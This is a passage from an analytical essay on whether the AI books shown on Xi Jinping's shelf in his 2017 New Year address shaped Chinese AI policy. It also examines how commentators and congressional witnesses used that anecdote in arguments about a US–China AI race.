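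Study sessions are partly for show as well. DigiChina quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote in 2007 that the leadership also uses them to send signals to lower officials, build consensus and improve its own image. Unlike a book on a shelf, though, a study session gives officials explicit instructions that they have to act on, such as to use AI in public services.

A second session on AI followed in April 2025, and DigiChina's *Forum* asked a group of specialists what it meant. None of them doubted that AI was a priority, but they stressed very different things:

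- Paul Triolo of the Asia Society took Xi's call for home-grown chips and software as a direct response to the threat from US policy, and summed up the mood as "game on for AI supremacy".
- Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought that China wanted to win by putting AI to use, and not by racing towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.
- Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed. The official report didn't mention large language models, and the lecturer came from an older branch of the field.
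- Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had called AI's risks "unprecedented" for the first time, and that a whole paragraph dealt with safety.

Specialists have drawn very different lessons from a detailed official report, so two book titles are weak evidence of the kind of AI policy Xi wanted.

His New Year address for 2026, which did mention AI, is somewhere in between. In the text published by Xinhua, he celebrated the year's results but did not assign any tasks. The address is still better evidence than the 2018 shelf because Xi mentioned AI himself.

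He has since gone much further. OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he told ministers at the Central Party School, which trains party officials, that AI was an "epoch-making" transformation and compared it to the industrial revolution. In July he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that he offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and announced a new international AI organisation, which 29 countries had signed up to the day before.

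### Whether the books influenced policy

A book can influence policy only if someone in government picks up an idea from it. With *The Gray Rhino*, officials and state media at least adopted a term that Wucker had coined. Her publisher claims far more on its page for the book, calling it "the book that is shaping China's planning and policy for the future". But the People's Daily started using the term just after a conference on financial risk, so the leadership may only have borrowed a good name for a problem it was already working on. Analysts told Leng that Beijing was trying to catch up with the way markets talk, or even lead it.

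The AI books have left even less of a trace. The 2017 AI plan divides the field into areas such as big data intelligence, swarm intelligence and autonomous systems, which have little in common with Domingos's five schools. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, the State Council gives its own reasons for acting: other countries' AI strategies, the need for new sources of economic growth, and problems such as an ageing population. The plan also mentions an earlier three-year AI programme, so it wasn't the start of Chinese AI policy.

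The State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017, nearly six months before the broadcast, so the display of the books can't have prompted it. The authorities announced a $2.1 billion technology project within days of the address, as the World Economic Forum pointed out, but that timing isn't good evidence that the display influenced policy either, because governments rarely put together projects of that size in a few days.

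The books could still have influenced the plan, since both were in print by the middle of 2016, early enough for Xi or one of the plan's drafters to have read them. To make this more than a possibility, someone would need to find a citation, a distinctive idea that the plan shares with one of the books, or a drafter who remembers using them. Domingos, who had more reason than most to claim some influence, did not claim any in his interview with Der Spiegel.

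## How the story was used in accounts of a US–China AI race

Domingos never claimed that his book had influenced Chinese policy, but business and security writers soon began opening articles on Chinese AI with its appearance on Xi's shelf, and in 2025 a former Pentagon official told the story to a committee of Congress. Most of them cited the books as evidence that China was serious about AI, then argued that someone else was in danger of falling behind.

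### The books and the AI park

In January 2018 OODA Loop, an American site on technology and security, wrote that Xi had "further signaled" his interest in making China a dominant AI power. It added that within a week of the address, China had announced a $2 billion office park for AI companies near Beijing. OODA Loop concluded that the books and the park together demonstrated China's "resolve" to carry out its 2017 AI plan.

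An article in CBBC Focus, the magazine of the China-Britain Business Council, which promotes trade between the two countries, also opened with the books and the park. But it based its case that China had the advantage on the country's 731 million internet users, its weak data protection laws, and the belief of Baidu's chief, Robin Li, that people in China were less afraid of robots than Americans were. It mentioned 25 arrests made possible by facial recognition at a beer festival in Qingdao. It warned that the United States was likely to fall behind in new technologies, likened the contest to the space race and finished with Vladimir Putin's remark that the leading country in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

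The World Economic Forum article of September 2018 treated the shelf as a guide to Xi's priorities. It reported that Chinese companies had received 48% of the world's investment in AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% the year before, while American companies received 38%. China was also ahead on AI patents, though researchers cited its academic papers less often than Western ones. The writer quoted his own book, *The UnRules*, on the need to think "exponentially", and wrote that Xi seemed to understand this, giving the park as his example.

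According to the World Economic Forum, the park would cost $2.1 billion over five years and house up to 400 companies. None of the three articles names an official, a document or a budget that connects the park with the books; they link the two only by date. The 2017 AI plan is a much simpler explanation for the park, and possibly for the books as well. The park's expected revenue of just over $7 billion a year was only about 5% of the plan's $150 billion target for 2030.

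### Domingos on the arms race

The arms race Domingos described in *The Master Algorithm* was between American political parties. In April 2018, Der Spiegel asked him about one between countries. The magazine introduced Xi as a reader of the book, with only the broadcast as evidence, and then asked Domingos whether Putin was right that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Domingos replied, "I agree with him, realistically."

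He argued that AI makes knowledge far easier to produce. He said one good machine learning system can do the work of a million people, in business or in espionage, so one country might come to produce a thousand times more knowledge than another. In 20 years, someone could have won the race. China might then control the world in practice, though not formally, because it would rule "the cyberworld".

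Domingos said only that China was more likely to win than Russia, not that it was more likely to win than the United States. He found it "entirely conceivable" that China would be ahead by 2025, as Eric Schmidt had predicted, but he praised the way American research moves from universities into companies. He also had doubts about China's most famous advantage, its huge pool of data. He said that Chinese data were often repetitive, that people who worry about their privacy hesitate to share good information, and that he might prefer to learn from European data.

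Domingos's argument is weakest where it goes from knowledge to power. He didn't explain why a country with better AI would stay ahead, or why its rivals couldn't steal the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), a survey of the dangers of racing, cites analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from an AI far cleverer than people. Rendall and his co-authors still think a decisive lead is possible, and that the fear of one could be dangerous even if unfounded.

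Domingos told Der Spiegel that seeing his book behind Xi was "both exciting and scary". He was excited because China was developing quickly and everyone could benefit from AI, and scared because an authoritarian government was using it to control its people. He said many Chinese leaders were engineers who saw society as another engineering problem. In the book he had looked forward to robots doing all the fighting, but in the interview he pointed out that a soldier in a democracy can refuse a bad order, whereas a computer just carries it out.

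A year later the trade site Datanami, now called BigDATAwire, interviewed Domingos for *People to Watch 2019* (2019). The interviewer mentioned the book on Xi's shelf and asked whether technology created mostly in universities would feed the next arms race. "It's already happening, unfortunately," Domingos replied. He thought the United States had to try to limit the race but also be ready to win it, which he called a difficult combination. He had told Der Spiegel that the US Department of Defense paid for a lot of his own university research. In March 2019 he appeared on the podcast Eye on AI, whose notes describe his view of the race as one between DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and China's "military and industrial dynamo".

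### Did the display start China's AI research?

In a 2023 review of *The Master Algorithm*, Joachim Kehr wrote that the book had "supposedly" reached Xi's shelf for the New Year address, "thus setting the signal" for intensive AI research in China with heavy government sponsorship. He attributed this to Der Spiegel's cover story of 4 March 2023, but he paraphrased the magazine without quoting it, so the causal claim may be his own. He is also careless with details, several times calling Pedro Domingos "Paolo".

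The dates count against the claim, whoever made it. The 2017 AI plan came before the broadcast, and Chinese AI was growing fast before the plan. According to a January 2018 report, the number of AI companies in China rose from 57 in 2007 to 592 by June 2017. Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep learning team, in 2014. Chinese start-ups attracted their 48% of global investment in 2017, and the broadcast was on the last night of that year.

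A milder version of the story, in which some official saw the two books and pushed an AI project a little harder, could still be true. But officials already had a national plan with targets in yuan, so seeing the books would have added very little incentive.

Publicity for *Augmented* has embellished the story in a different way. In late 2026, the websites of Brett King and his publisher, Marshall Cavendish, said that Xi "cited" the book, though further down King's site said only that Xi had it on his bookshelf. An author's note on the bookselling site AbeBooks says that Xi "recommended" *Augmented* as one of two books on AI that he had read. Xi neither cited nor recommended the book in the address that Xinhua published.

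AlphaGo's victories at Go, the ancient Chinese board game, are a better candidate for a single event that changed Chinese policy. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, describes them in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. In March 2016 the program, from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one while more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese teenager who was then the world's best player. Kai-Fu Lee calls these victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that frightened the United States into the space race, and notes that the government issued its AI plan less than two months after Ke's defeat.

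Unlike the bookshelf, AlphaGo's matches came before the plan, and they showed a vast audience what the technology could do in a game that Chinese people care about. The 2016 match is a more convincing cause than the 2017 one, which left only two months to write a national strategy from scratch. Lee makes the sequence neater than it was. He writes that Chinese investors had "already responded" to the plan in 2017 with their 48% of global funding, but the plan came out more than halfway through that year. AlphaGo probably sped up a policy that China had other reasons to adopt, since the State Council's own reasons for acting included foreign AI strategies and an ageing population.

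### A Pentagon memory

Longer and more official accounts of Chinese AI rarely mention the bookshelf. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, starts from the State Council's plan. Transformer's 2026 history of the race story, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, also starts from the plan, and covers lobbying, election money and newspaper advertisements but not the bookshelf.

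The exception is Mark Beall, who helped to set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now lobbies on AI policy. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists in Washington, Beall (2025) recalled watching Xi's speech from his Pentagon office in 2018 and seeing *The Master Algorithm* "displayed very conspicuously" behind Xi. He called it a very clear sign "to us in the leadership of the Defense Department" of what was at stake. He told the story again on 25 June 2025 at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), this time calling the book a sign that China's leaders had taken AI very seriously "even back in 2018".

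Beall did not say that Xi had read the book, and he was right that China's leaders took AI seriously. Some details of his account are off, though. The address was broadcast on 31 December 2017, so if he saw it in 2018, he was watching a recording. "Conspicuously" overstates how much one book stood out on full shelves, and he didn't mention King's book. The story isn't in his written statement for the hearing, which goes straight from the headlines about a race to his main argument, so he seems to have added it as an opening anecdote.

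In that argument, Beall said smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in a single year. He also distinguished between two races. He wants America to win the first, which is for commercial and military advantage. The second is towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and he wrote in his statement that it "cannot be won – only survived". He therefore proposed strict export controls and a narrow dialogue with China about superintelligence.

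The other speakers presented evidence besides the bookshelf. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of building its model with the help of American ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic, an American AI company, argued that the competition "fundamentally runs on compute", meaning computing power, and asked for tighter controls on chip exports. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and showed DeepSeek's privacy policy, which says it stores users' data in China.

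In January 2026, Pottinger told another House committee that the United States should stop selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China (*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026). He too used Xi as evidence, but he quoted Xi's words. Xi had called technology "the main battleground" of geopolitical competition in 2024, and in April 2025 he had told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies.

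### The forecasts of 2018, eight years on

The retellings of 2018 often implied that China was about to overtake the United States, or in some respects already had. In private investment, the United States instead moved far ahead. According to Meta-Guide, a website on AI, private AI investment in 2024 was $109.1 billion in the United States, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion. The 2017 figures covered only start-ups, but that difference in definition can't explain a change that large.

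Figures for private investment do leave out spending by the Chinese state. Pottinger estimated that Beijing had put $145 billion into semiconductors since 2014 and set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. But government announcements can overstate state spending, because they may include money that is planned but not yet spent. In 2019 The Intercept quoted Elsa Kania, an analyst at a Washington think tank, who was alarmed that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI.

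Schmidt's date of 2025 has also passed, and the leading AI companies are still American. Pottinger told Congress that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap would grow to 17 times by 2027. He quoted Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, who gave at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. Pottinger was arguing for export controls and chose quotations that supported his case, but Lin had no obvious reason to understate his own company's prospects.

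Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones in quality. Beall said in May 2025 that Chinese breakthroughs had "erased our lead", but then said that DeepSeek's models matched what American models could do a few months earlier, at a tenth of the cost. By that comparison, the US still had a short lead. Domingos's forecast was for about 2038, so it is too early to judge it.

### Whether it is a race

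People who call AI development a race can cite plenty of evidence. China's State Council wrote of international competition in 2017. Georgetown University's CSET, in its introduction to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), says Xi stressed the importance of achieving superiority in AI. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and the contest one that the United States "can and must win". On this view, a country that slows down alone gives its rival the advantage. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who testified alongside Beall, warned that America could fail if "we take counsel of our fears" and let China overtake it.

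Critics reply that only one side is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the race for global dominance began as "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. According to this argument, the real race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mostly between American companies. In 2018, Domingos similarly told Der Spiegel that the arms race was "farthest along" between companies.

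Transformer gives the fullest evidence for this view. China's AI+ Initiative, the main outline of its national AI strategy, is about using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

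Much of this evidence has two possible explanations, however. Chinese companies may spend little on AGI because their government wants something else, or because they can't get the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a strategy of spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of industrial data. It would also suit a country that had fallen behind in a race. The lack of a central computing project is more informative, because China could pool the chips it already has. If it started doing so, the critics' case would look much weaker.

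The critics also ask who gains from the story, though a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy request, according to Transformer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz, who held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", use the race to argue against regulation. But companies' interests differ. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and says that America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic wants to keep the chips out.

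The word "race" can also change what governments do. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing: the rival may win, the competition may lead to war, and both sides may neglect safety until people lose control of AI altogether. They quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the third danger is real, he is wrong, because a country could come first and still lose control of the AI it built.

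Talk of a race may also help start one. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.
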